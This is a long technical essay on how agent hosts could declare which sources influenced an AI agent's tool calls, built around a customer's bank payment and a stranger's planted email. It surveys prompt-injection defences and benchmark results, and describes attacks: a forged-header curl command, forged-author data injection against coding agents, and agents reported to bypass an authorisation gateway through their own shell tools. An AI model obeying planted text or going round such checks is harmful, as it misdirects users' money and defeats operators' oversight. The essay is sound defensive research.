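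A bank could begin in logging mode, as Google did with fetch metadata. The logs would show how many undeclared calls come from agents and how often the bank would ask customers a question. They would show much less about attacks, because until hosts send declarations, the logs would record Ana's payments to the plumber and the stranger the same way, as payments to a new payee from an unknown source.

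## How can the agent host work out what influenced a call?

The fullest declaration in the bank example listed every source in the model's context and gave a source for each argument. The agent host can write the list from its own records, because it put every message into the context. Finding the source of each argument is harder. A browser can identify the page that started a request, but a host has only the text that went into the model and the tool call that came out, so it must infer which parts of the text led to the call. Existing methods differ mainly in how much the host must infer.

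### One label for the whole context

The most cautious method assumes that everything in the context influenced the call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define it using an older security technique that attaches labels to data and carries them along as programs copy and combine it. In the simplest version, each message is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The label of a context with *n* messages is:

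```
label(context) = label(m1) ⊔ label(m2) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(mn)
```

The join operator, ⊔, returns the less trusted of two labels, so the context is only as trusted as the least trusted message in it. The host gives the same label to whatever the model writes next, because it can't tell exactly which messages the model used. Under a strict policy, the host then refuses every consequential call labelled U.

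Here is Ana's task under this rule, if her agent opens her emails one at a time:

| New text in the context | Its label | Context label afterwards | Next call, and its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions and Ana's request | T | T | Open the first email: T |
| A newsletter | U | U | Open the next email: U |
| The plumber's invoice | U | U | Check Ana's bank balance: U |
| Her balance, from the bank | T | U | Pay the plumber: U |

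As with the session labels in SEP-1913, every call after the first email is untrusted, and the trusted bank balance doesn't change that. The stranger's message isn't in this table. The payment to the plumber would have the same label if nobody had attacked Ana, so the label shows only that an attack was possible.

Costa and colleagues also describe a richer version, in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and joining two labels means taking the union of their sets. The host can then fill in the `context` list in its declaration without guessing.

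The strict policy has a large downside. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* using FORGE, a monitor that checks each call before the host makes it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. They tested each policy in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the results below, the host also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a mild defence by itself.

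| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential calls from an untrusted context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Separate rules for actions and their arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably complete more tasks and fall for fewer attacks, but the strict policy would still refuse a payment after an email.

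### Keeping outside text away from the planning model

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, can avoid those refusals by keeping untrusted data out of the context. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the host stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to someone on Slack. The model calls the mail tool and gets back the name `#read_emails_0`. It then proposes a Slack message with that name in place of the text, and the host fills in the emails when it makes the call. The model never receives the text of the emails, so its choice of tool and recipient keeps the label T. Only the body of the message is untrusted, and a policy can allow that while still requiring a trusted recipient.

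This works for copying text but not for tasks that require reading it. For those, FIDES uses a second, "quarantined" model with no tools. It reads the hidden text and puts its answer into another variable, in a format the planning model chose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits this two-model design to Willison, who called it the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. FIDES adds a label for how much information an answer can hold. A free-text answer could contain new instructions, but a yes or no gives an attacker control of only one bit, so a policy may let the planning model act on it.

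With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1 (both are 2024 models). With the policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because it hides data.

For Ana's invoice, the quarantined model could extract the amount and the account number, and the planning model could pass them to the bank without reading them. The host could then trust the decision to pay but not the account number. A policy that requires a trusted payee would block the payment whether the number belonged to the plumber or the stranger.

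CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, commits to the whole plan in advance. A model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside. For Ana, the program might look like this (the function names are invented):

```
mail    = read_mail(last=12)
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the plumber's invoice", mail)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
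```

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), these programs use a restricted form of Python, and the system checks each tool call against the origin of its inputs. Planted text can't add a line to the program, so the stranger can't cause a second payment or a forwarded email. The quarantined model reads all twelve messages, however, so he can still affect the value of `invoice.account`, and the label on that value has to include all twelve senders. If the program first selected the messages from the plumber's address, the label would contain only the plumber. The paper also argues that Python is a poor choice because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

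A plan written in advance fails when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Nobody can write the program for "follow the instructions in John's email" before reading the email. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, contains many tasks that force an agent to change its plan. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested.

### Finding a source for each argument

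The host can let the model read everything, instead of hiding outside text from it, and then trace the values in the call. The simplest way is to search for them in the text the model read. If an account number appears in only one message, the host can reasonably name that message as the source. This works less well for an amount like 100, which may appear in many messages.

FORGE takes a more general approach by recording every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows to whatever may have depended on it. Its policies can follow those arrows back through any number of steps. The graph alone is no more precise than a context label, because each message from the model depends on the model's entire history. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because an extra arrow causes at most an unnecessary refusal, while a missing one could hide an attack. They gain precision from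 rules for particular actions, which check whether the user asked for the effect and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. In their test, these rules raised task completion from 33.2% to 62.5%, still about 21 points below the agent with no policy.

*Agent-Sentry* has the model label the source of each argument. The host adds two fields to every tool argument. The model uses one to identify the earlier step that supplied the value and the other to mark the value as copied, derived or made up. The host removes both fields before making the call.

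A hijacked model could fill them in wrongly, so the host also searches the raw text of all untrusted results. If the model attributes an account number to Ana and the host finds it in an email, the mismatch counts against the call. Each call then goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier trained on earlier runs looks at the sequence of tools and the sources of the arguments, without interpreting any retrieved text. It allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
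2. For undecided calls, the host looks up values such as payees and file names in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if they are on the list or have a trusted source that it can verify.
3. If that doesn't settle it, a language model compares the call with the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted text.

In tests on 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, the system blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. However, the researchers replayed recorded attacks from existing benchmarks, so nobody had written the planted text to get past these checks. They acknowledge that the third check won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

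Costa and colleagues mention another approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that could shorten the `context` list. It identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The host could rerun the last step of Ana's task with only her request and the plumber's email in the context. If the model proposed the same payment, the host could leave the other senders off the list for that step.

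### How ROPE sets its rules before reading outside text

The basic problem with a fixed rule for each argument is that the acceptable source depends on the task. If Ana types an account number, a call that uses a different number taken from an email is suspicious. If she asks the agent to make the payment described in the plumber's email, the account number has to come from that email. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) to choose the rule for each task.

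ROPE trusts three origins: the user's own request and identity, content from a source that she named and the platform can authenticate, and her own records, such as a bank's log of her past payments. It works as follows:

1. Before any tasks begin, the developers list the tools that change something and the arguments that could do harm, and give each argument a default rule. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this list and the researchers reviewed it.
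2. When a request arrives, a model known as the router reads it together with the list and some facts about the user's account. It notes which sources the user named and changes any default that doesn't suit the task. It never reads emails or web pages, so planted text cannot influence the rules.
3. The agent starts work and may read anything. Ordinary code labels each item by origin, using platform data such as the authenticated sender of an email. It ignores what the text claims about itself.
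4. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, ordinary code checks every argument on the list against its rule and blocks the call if any of them fails.

These are the main rules:

| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| `PROMPT` | Those in the user's request or identity |
| `SOURCED` | Those, plus values from a source she named |
| `RECORD` | Those in her request, identity or own records |
| `CONST` | One value, which the router fixes from the request |
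| `EXPLICIT` | None; this is the default for irreversible actions such as deleting a repository |
| `FREE` | Any value, for things like the wording of an email |

For the first three rules, the value must appear in an accepted text as a separate string, not as part of a longer one, so a trusted message that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable.

Suppose Ana writes "Pay the invoice my plumber emailed me", and her account information links the plumber to an address at plumber.example. The router names that address as a source and sets the rule for the account number to `SOURCED`. The payment to the plumber goes through because his account number appears in an authenticated message from him. ROPE blocks the payment to the stranger because that number appears only in the stranger's message. The stranger can sign his email as the plumber but cannot send it from the plumber's address.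 ROPE could thus distinguish two payments that get the same context label, without asking Ana anything.

This depends on the invoice being in the email itself. A file or web page has no internal record of who wrote which part, so ROPE treats all of it as untrusted unless something like a digital signature identifies the author. In one test without any attack, a user asked the agent to download his electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions inside. ROPE refused the payment because the company's account number appeared only in the bill.

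Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on 60 AgentDyn tasks and 560 attacks. They also replaced the router with fixed policies to find out how much it contributed. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
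| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value found anywhere is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |

Choosing rules for each task let ROPE complete about as many tasks as the most permissive policy while stopping nearly all the attacks. Of the other defences that let few attacks through, DRIFT completed the most tasks, at 18.3%. Attackers who rewrote their text over several rounds to defeat ROPE made almost no progress, because new wording doesn't change where an account number came from.

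The router has to be a good model. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, 5.8% of attacks succeeded, mainly because it relaxed 67 default rules, whereas Opus relaxed two. Forbidding the router to relax any default brought the rate back to zero for all three cheaper routers tested, but the agent then completed at most 18.3% of the tasks.

The agents in these tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all older models. Better models would complete more of the tasks, but they wouldn't remove ROPE's main drawback, which is that it refuses some legitimate calls. With no attack present, 96 tasks across AgentDyn and AgentDojo failed after ROPE refused a call. In 83 of them, the legitimate value appeared only in content that an attacker could have written.

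### Labels on text the agent writes

Searching for a value works only if the agent hasn't changed it. If Ana's agent adds up three invoices, the total may not appear in any of them, and ROPE would refuse it under any rule that requires a source. Summaries and translations cause the same problem because they can convey a source's content without repeating its words.

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built after measuring how often agents leak data between websites, tries to keep labels attached to rewritten text:

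1. When the agent reads a page, the browser saves the text in a database with the page's origin.
2. After each response, the browser asks the agent's model which new pieces of information the response contains and which database entries each one came from. A new piece gets the origins of all those entries.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, the browser looks up the text's origins. If any of them differs from the page's own origin, the browser pauses and asks the user, naming the origins involved.

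If the agent reads a list of prices and works out the average, the average gets the list's origin. Giving every response all the origins in the agent's history would be safer, but it would cause many needless questions about text that came only from the current page.

SOPGuard reduced violations to zero on Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, but they don't count a transfer as a violation once the user has approved it. The result therefore shows that the browser intercepted the transfers, but not whether users would make the right decision about them. SOPGuard made no measurable difference to task scores on four benchmarks and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%.

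The researchers also compared the model's labels with labels assigned by people, using a score that is 1 when the two sets match exactly. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, and the researchers warn that SOPGuard may not suit weaker models. None of the three is current, so accuracy may well have improved. The more lasting weakness is that the model assigning the labels also reads the planted text. Wang and colleagues wrote attacks intended to make it attribute the text only to the attacker's page. Hand-written versions had almost no effect, and optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly.

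SOPGuard wouldn't help Ana much, because its labels are web origins. The plumber's account number and the stranger's both come from her webmail, so she would get the same question about both payments.

A host can also look for rewritten text without the agent's help. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log after a run has finished. It first searches each call for a unique marker it had added to the source, then for shared sequences of characters, then for similar meaning. Finally, it compares meaning again using small sections of the source, since a comparison with a whole long page can miss one planted paragraph. In one test case, a web page told a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, "but rewrite it in polished analyst language". The report shared no exact passage with the source, but the comparison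 of meaning still connected them.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they created. In half of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive call. About 92% of NeuroTaint's reports were correct, and it found 93.5% of the real cases. It did far better than their version of FIDES, but that version mostly checks whether a path exists from an untrusted tool to a sensitive one. It lacks the context label that Costa and colleagues define, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original FIDES. NeuroTaint works on finished runs, so it could help Ana's bank investigate a bad payment but not stop one.

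### When planted text affects only the decision to act

Planted text can also set off a call without supplying any of its values, as with the instruction to pay the plumber's latest invoice again. A false statement can do the same without containing any instruction. Suppose Ana writes: "When the plumber emails to say the boiler is fixed, pay him 240 dollars at account 4471." The boiler is still broken, but someone sends her an email claiming that it works. Her agent reads the email and pays. The host would declare:

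```
Agent-Provenance: amount=user, account=user,
                  context=(user mail:stranger.example)
```

Every argument comes from Ana, and the declaration is accurate. The payment is still harmful because a false statement in an email triggered it. The table compares this payment with the two earlier ones and shows what each method would do, based on the published designs.

| Payment | Context label | ROPE | SOPGuard |
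|---|---|---|---|
| To the plumber, with the number from his email | Untrusted | Allows it, if it can authenticate him | Asks Ana |
| To the stranger, with the number from the planted text | Untrusted | Blocks it | Asks Ana |
| To Ana's own choice of account, after the false email | Untrusted | Allows it | Allows it |

Only the context label flags the third payment, and it flags everything else in the same way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that planted text may still lead an agent to misuse a value that ROPE accepts. *Agent-Sentry* is more exposed, because its classifier relies on at least one argument of every injected call coming from an untrusted source. In FIDES, the quarantined model could read the email and answer "yes" when asked whether the boiler is fixed. If the policy lets the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, that answer is enough to release the money.

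The illustrative bank policy would also accept the payment under rule 4 if it is within Ana's limit. The bank could ask her whenever the `context` list contains an outside source, but then it would also question payments she had dictated in full, just because her agent had read some mail first.

ROPE's `EXPLICIT` rule gives partial protection when an action is irreversible. For example, the router allows a deletion only if Ana's request calls for one. If she names a repository while asking for a summary of it, planted text cannot get the agent to delete it, even though the name came from her. The rule doesn't help with the boiler payment, because she did ask for that.

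If NeuroTaint finds no trace of an untrusted source in a call, it tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. Without the false email, Ana's agent would have had no reason to pay, so NeuroTaint should report the email as an influence. Each untrusted source needs its own test, so a full inbox needs many. The result is also only one model's prediction about another, and the confidence score is the predicting model's own estimate. A genuine email from the plumber would produce the same result, since the agent wouldn't have paid without that one either.

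False information can also steer a choice between legitimate options. In an example from *PIPES*, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims a 4.9 in the description tags it controls, and the agent orders from it. The tags contain no instruction, and the order names a real restaurant from the platform's list. The platform can prevent this by checking each field before the model reads it and removing any claim that its author has no authority to make. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent's model, this screening cut the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 84.7% to 2.3%, while the agent did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. The screening relies on a language model that reads the hostile text.

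### Labels lost in memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, but a label that lasts only one session can't show where those notes came from. Suppose Ana's agent reads her mail in March and saves a note that the plumber has a new account number, taken from the stranger's email. In April she asks it to pay the plumber, and it finds the number in its notes. If the host hasn't kept the label, it can only give the source as the agent's memory, which hides the stranger's part in the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes the related point that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

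Cai and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent stored a confidential forecast in one session and used it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. A host that summarizes a long conversation would similarly have to give the summary the labels of all the text it replaces. A single email in the original conversation would then make the summary permanently untrusted.

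The opposite risk is that untrusted data gets into a record that other rules rely on. ROPE accepts values from the user's records, so an agent that could write freely to those records could turn the stranger's account number into a trusted one. Ma and colleagues therefore require any call that writes to such a record to pass a check at least as strict as the checks on later calls that use the record. They prove that the records stay clean if they start clean and every write meets this condition.

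The same applies to Ana's saved payees, since the bank's rule 4 lets her agent pay them without her confirmation. Adding a payee falls under rule 5, so the bank would ask her first. If she approved the stranger by mistake, her agent could keep paying him, within her limit, without the bank asking her again.

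## Why should a service believe the declaration, and what does it reveal about the user?

Suppose Ana's agent host has traced the account number to the stranger's email and sends her bank an accurate declaration. The bank cannot tell it from a false one. Fetch metadata mostly avoids this problem because nearly everyone uses a browser built on the engine behind Chrome, Firefox or Safari, and their makers lose nothing when a bank refuses a forged transfer. An attacker who forges the headers also gains nothing without the victim's cookie. There are many agent hosts, they already hold their users' credentials, and some of their operators lose money when a service refuses a call.

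Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, reports that large technology companies and "thousands of developers" are racing to build agents. One of these developers might earn a commission on every purchase its agent completes. Each honest `outside` label may lead to a question for the customer, who may then abandon the purchase, so the developer earns more by labelling everything `user`. It doesn't have to lie, because it can choose a simple tracing method that misses many sources.

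The declaration matters most for calls that the service might refuse, and there the host's interests and the service's can differ. According to slides from a July 2025 IETF meeting, incentives are aligned because users, agents and sites all want the task to succeed, which is true of purchases the user wants. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note that covers AI systems acting for a user, requires such software to put its user's interests before its maker's. A host that hid sources to protect its commission would break that rule, but the note includes no way for the bank to detect this.

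### Keeping the declaration out of the model's reach

An honest operator can also lose control of the declaration. Many agents have a shell, which is a tool for running typed commands, or a tool that sends any web request the model composes. Either one lets the model write whatever headers it likes. The stranger's email might get Ana's agent to run something like this:

```
curl api.bank.example/payments
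     -H "Authorization: Bearer (Ana's token)"
     -H "Agent-Provenance: account=user, context=(user)"
     -d "amount=240&account=(the stranger's)"
```

The bank would receive a declaration naming Ana as the only source. A script on a web page couldn't do this with fetch metadata, because browsers don't let scripts set those headers, but a command run in a shell can set any header.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports the same kind of bypass. The paper presents a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala therefore wants operators to disable the overlapping tools and restrict the agent's network access. The gateway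 also holds the passwords and tokens. The agent refers to them by name, and the gateway supplies the real values only after approving the call.

The same arrangement would suit a declaration:

1. The model proposes a payment and refers to Ana's token by name.
2. A component that the model cannot reach deletes any `Agent-Provenance` header from the proposed request.
3. It writes a new header from the host's own records and adds the token.
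4. It sends the request to the bank.

If planted text now makes the model run curl, the request has no token and fails the bank's sign-in check, just as a request with forged fetch metadata would.

The host's records need protection too. If the model can download a web page through the shell, the host has to label the shell's output as outside content, or the declaration will omit the page.

Kodathala's gateway ties each call to the last message the user signed, then applies rules about tools and arguments. It doesn't track sources. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, it blocked all seven calls that attackers induced, but also one legitimate first-time payment, so a payment like Ana's to her plumber is difficult for this design too.

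### How an agent host signs a request

The bank also needs to know which host wrote the declaration. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request with a private key. The sender publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed those parts and that nobody has changed them since.

Web Bot Auth applies this standard to bots and agents. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote its current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). An IETF working group took it over on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. It is meant to improve on three older ways of identifying bots. Anyone can copy the name that a bot gives in its User-Agent header. Lists of IP addresses are confusing on cloud platforms, where bot operators usually rent their addresses. And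 an agent that visits the whole web can't agree on a shared secret with every site in advance.

For Ana's payment, it would work like this:

1. Her agent host publishes its public keys in a directory, a file at a fixed path on its own domain.
2. When it is ready to send the payment, the host lists the parts of the request it wants to sign and signs them with its private key.
3. It adds three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the directory, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and identifies the key, and `Signature` contains the signature itself.
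4. The bank fetches the directory over HTTPS, or uses a saved copy, and picks out the key.
5. The bank collects the same parts from the request it received, checks the signature against them, and checks that it hasn't expired.

In step 4, the bank has to record which address each key came from. If it looked up keys by their identifier alone, an attacker could sign with his own key, put another company's address in `Signature-Agent`, and have the bank attribute the request to that company.

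The draft requires the host to sign very little. A payment needs much more:

| Part of the request | Value in Ana's payment | Must the host sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | api.bank.example | Yes, alone or as part of the full address |
| `Signature-Agent` | Address of the host's key directory | Yes |
| Creation and expiry times | One minute apart | Yes; the draft recommends at most 24 hours |
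| Method and path | POST, /payments | No, but recommended |
| Digest of the body | A fingerprint of the amount and account number | No |
| `Agent-Provenance` | The declaration | No, but the draft allows extra headers |

A signature covering only the required parts would be valid for any request to the bank until it expired. Someone who intercepted it could attach it to a different payment or declaration, although they would also need Ana's token to move money. Meunier and Major make signing the body optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body worth protecting. The bank would have to require the parts in the last three rows. It could also require a one-time value, called a nonce, and reject any it has already accepted, which would stop anyone from submitting the same order twice within the minute.

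The check can show that the signature is valid or invalid, or it can leave the signature unverified, for example because the key directory is offline. The draft advises services to distinguish unverified signatures from invalid ones, since an outage doesn't show that the sender is dishonest.

Few agents sign their requests so far. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October without announcing it, and that only a small share were signed by the end of the month.

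### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose Ana's host wrongly declares that the stranger's account number came from her, and signs the declaration. Every check in the list above succeeds. The signature proves that the host made the statement and that nobody altered it on the way, but the host could have been lying or mistaken. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from a certain address signed the message, and that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They suggest that an agent might sign a header expressing its intent, so a provenance header would fit into the protocol, but they add that such statements are "only worth as much as the party making them". Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point in *Intent, Not Identity*, that knowing who is knocking at a door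 doesn't tell the owner whether to open it.

The signature makes the host accountable for its declarations. If Ana disputes a payment that her host declared as `account=user`, the bank can prove that the host made that declaration. The draft forbids signing with a secret shared by the host and the bank, because the bank could then have produced the signature itself. Over time, the bank could also compare hosts. If customers dispute one host's `user` payments ten times as often as another's, the bank can stop believing that host's declarations.

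However, a dishonest operator can abandon its address and start again under a new one, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this. The bank would therefore have to treat unfamiliar hosts as untrusted, so somebody has to keep a list of trusted ones. Cloudflare runs such a programme, and its *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that generally acts for an end user, whose platform signs its requests and which complies with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community accepts that the programme is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers but objects that one company decides who gets in, partly by traffic volume. A careful host with few users could fail that test. A bank is better placed than most websites because it issues the access tokens for its API and could check each host first.

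### What attestation and audits would add

Remote attestation would give the bank evidence about the host's software as well as the host's name. A security chip in the host's server records a fingerprint of the software that starts on it. The bank sends a random number, and the chip signs both the number and the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The bank can then compare the fingerprint with that of an independently audited version. If the operator had changed the code to label everything `user`, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

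The approved code can still produce a false declaration. It may trace an argument to the wrong source, because tracing relies partly on inference. The operator could also give it false inputs, for example by presenting the stranger's email as something Ana typed. Every software update would need a new review, so attestation is most practical for large hosts that run in data centres. It would also give banks a say over which software their customers may use. If Ana modified an open-source host and ran it on her own laptop, her bank would have to treat it as unknown, however careful she was.

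At the W3C session on agentic browsing in November 2025, AramZS compared the problem to an "evil browser" and doubted that web standards could protect anyone from an evil agent. Browser defenses against request forgery have never had to address a malicious browser, because such a browser already has the user's cookies.

An auditor checks the host's records afterwards. Kodathala's gateway writes every decision to a log in which each entry contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the database could recompute all the hashes, so the most recent one has to be stored somewhere else too. Ana's host could send that hash to the bank with each declaration. After a disputed payment, an auditor could check whether the stranger's email was in the log before the payment, without worrying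 that the host had added or removed it later. But the auditor can't tell from the log whether an entry was true when the host wrote it.

The bank could test that by opening accounts for invented customers, connecting them to an agent host, sending them emails with harmless planted instructions and checking whether the declarations name the right senders. This would catch carelessness as well as lying, and it wouldn't require access to real customers' mail.

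### Calls that pass through several agents

So far, one host has both read the emails and called the bank, but a call may pass through several programs. Suppose Ana's assistant reads her mail and tells a payment agent, run by another company, to pay the account given in the stranger's email. The payment agent sends the order through a gateway, which looks up an exchange rate and contacts the bank.

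The payment agent has read only one message, the assistant's instruction, and could easily treat the assistant as its user. Its declaration would then omit the stranger. To prevent this, each program must combine the declaration it received with its own sources, using the same join operation (⊔) as for context labels.

```
declaration sent = declaration received ⊔ own sources
```

For a list of sources, this means adding entries and never removing any. For a single value, it means that `user` can change to `outside` but never back. Browsers apply the same rule to redirects, where a `cross-site` value stays `cross-site`. A program that receives no declaration should start from `unknown`.

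| Program | What it adds | Sources declared without the rule | Sources declared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant | Her request and two emails | user, plumber, stranger | user, plumber, stranger |
| Payment agent | Nothing | user | user, plumber, stranger |
| Gateway | An exchange rate | user, rate site | user, plumber, stranger, rate site |

Sources for individual arguments would follow the same rule. If a program copies the account number unchanged, it copies the number's source too. If the gateway converts the amount into another currency, the new amount gets both the plumber and the rate site as sources.

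A browser can enforce its redirect rule because it follows every redirect itself and keeps the full history. No single program has the full history of Ana's payment, so each company along the way has to follow the rule.

Signatures can partly help with this. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that fetches a page through a remote browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that covers the agent's signature and everything that signature covers. The website can check both signatures, which show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. If the browser changes anything the agent signed, it must not cover the agent's signature and can only sign the request in its own name.

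Unlike a remote browser, which mostly passes a request along, Ana's payment agent writes a new one. Her assistant never signed a message to the bank, so the payment agent has no signed message to forward. The assistant would have to sign a separate declaration, tied to this payment, that the other programs could attach to their requests. The draft leaves this kind of delegation to future documents. The payment agent could still discard the declaration and declare that the order came straight from Ana. The bank can therefore rely on the chain only as far back as the companies it trusts.

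### Forged source data

An attacker may also try to corrupt the information about sources. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies planted content that contains no instruction but imitates the trusted details around it, such as an email's sender or a comment's author. The software that fetched the content records the true author, but the model misreads the text and attributes it to someone else. The agent then continues the user's task using the attacker's data.

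In one demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. An attacker had posted a comment that seemed to include a second comment from the maintainer, and the agent ran the attacker's command. Three widely used coding agents were vulnerable. They asked the developer for permission before running the command but described it as the maintainer's fix, so the developer had little reason to refuse.

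Choi and colleagues also compared forged data with ordinary planted instructions in AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the instructions worked in 0.2% of attempts and the forged data in 49.1%, so the model's resistance to planted instructions gave it little protection against forged data. A guard model that checks whether each action fits the user's request made little difference, because the actions did fit it. Only the strictest version of CaMeL, the system that plans before reading and tracks where data came from, stopped every attack. It cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models may be harder to fool in this way.

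The reliability of a provenance declaration depends on what assigns its labels. Suppose the stranger's email makes Ana's agent believe that the plumber sent the new account number. If the host asks the model for the number's source, the model may name the plumber, and the host would then sign a false declaration without detecting the error. If ordinary code takes the source from the mail provider's record of the sender, as ROPE does, the declaration still names the stranger. In that case, the bank's question to Ana would be more reliable than her agent's explanation.

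The code has to be right, though. CaMeL's normal version let 23.1% of the forged-data attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the untrusted label from values that CaMeL's second model extracted from a tool's response. A host with the same bug would unintentionally sign incorrect declarations and send them to the bank.

### What the bank would learn about Ana

An accurate declaration, however, can reveal too much about the user. To pay one invoice, Ana's agent read a dozen messages, and the full `context` list names everyone who sent them, who might include a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a recruiter. The bank doesn't need to know any of this, and the payment agent and the gateway would receive it too. Because the host has signed the list, it is also lasting evidence of who Ana corresponds with, which a court or a thief could obtain from the bank.

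Replacing the names with hashes wouldn't help much, because the bank could hash the names of all known clinics and law firms and look for matches.

*Web User Agents* says software acting for a user should reveal no more to websites than necessary. Fetch metadata follows this principle, since `cross-site` doesn't name the other site. Web Bot Auth tries to protect users by identifying the company behind an agent rather than the person using it. The June 2026 version by Meunier and Major stated that a signing key "MUST NOT be tied to a specific human individual". The September version explains the danger of doing this but no longer forbids it. Both versions warn against signing information that could link someone's activity in different places, and a list of everything an agent has read could do that.

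The bank has three main options:

| Design | What the bank learns from Ana's payment | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of sources | The plumber, the stranger and ten other senders | Spot the mismatch and check every source against its own records |
| One coarse value | That the agent read something from outside | Refuse password changes and ask about new payees |
| Published policy that the host checks | Nothing about her sources | Rely on the host's decision |

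Under the third design, the bank would publish its rules, such as requiring a new payee's account number to come from the user or a sender she named. The host would download the rules, compare them with its own records and either send the payment, ask Ana or stop. The record of what Ana read would stay with the host. At the W3C session, Victor Huang argued for treating the agent and the browser as separate, so that the browser can enforce fixed rules on an unpredictable agent. But this design returns the decision to the host. A host that loses its commission when a purchase fails would be checking its own compliance, and, as with Block's check, it would lack the bank's information about suspicious accounts. Attestation would be more useful here than in the other two designs, because the bank would depend entirely on the host's software.

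A compromise is possible. The host could name the sources of the arguments that matter and reduce the rest of the context to a single value:

```
Agent-Provenance: amount=mail:plumber.example,
                  account=mail:stranger.example,
                  context=outside
```

The bank can still spot the mismatch and ask Ana about it. It learns of two senders instead of twelve, and one of them is the plumber she is trying to pay. However, it can no longer recognise a known attacker who influenced the agent without supplying any of the values. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a payment. The host could reveal even less by reporting only whether the two sources match, much as Sec-Fetch-Site reports a relationship without names, but the bank's question to Ana would then be vaguer.

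Hiding the host's identity as well would make accountability harder, because a bank that didn't know which host had sent a false declaration couldn't stop trusting that host. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early draft that has had little security analysis, explores ways for bots to authenticate without identifying themselves. This approach could suit an agent that only reads public pages.

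### Treating agents worse than people

Any provenance declaration also tells the service that an agent is making the call. At the W3C session, AramZS asked why he wouldn't charge agents different prices, and added that as a publisher he was "well incentivized" to give people with agents in their browsers a bad experience. Another participant, dveditz, said a shop could mark the real price as unsafe for agents and offer them a "safe" button with a higher price. He thought a well-known company would avoid the scandal but could imagine many small shops trying it.

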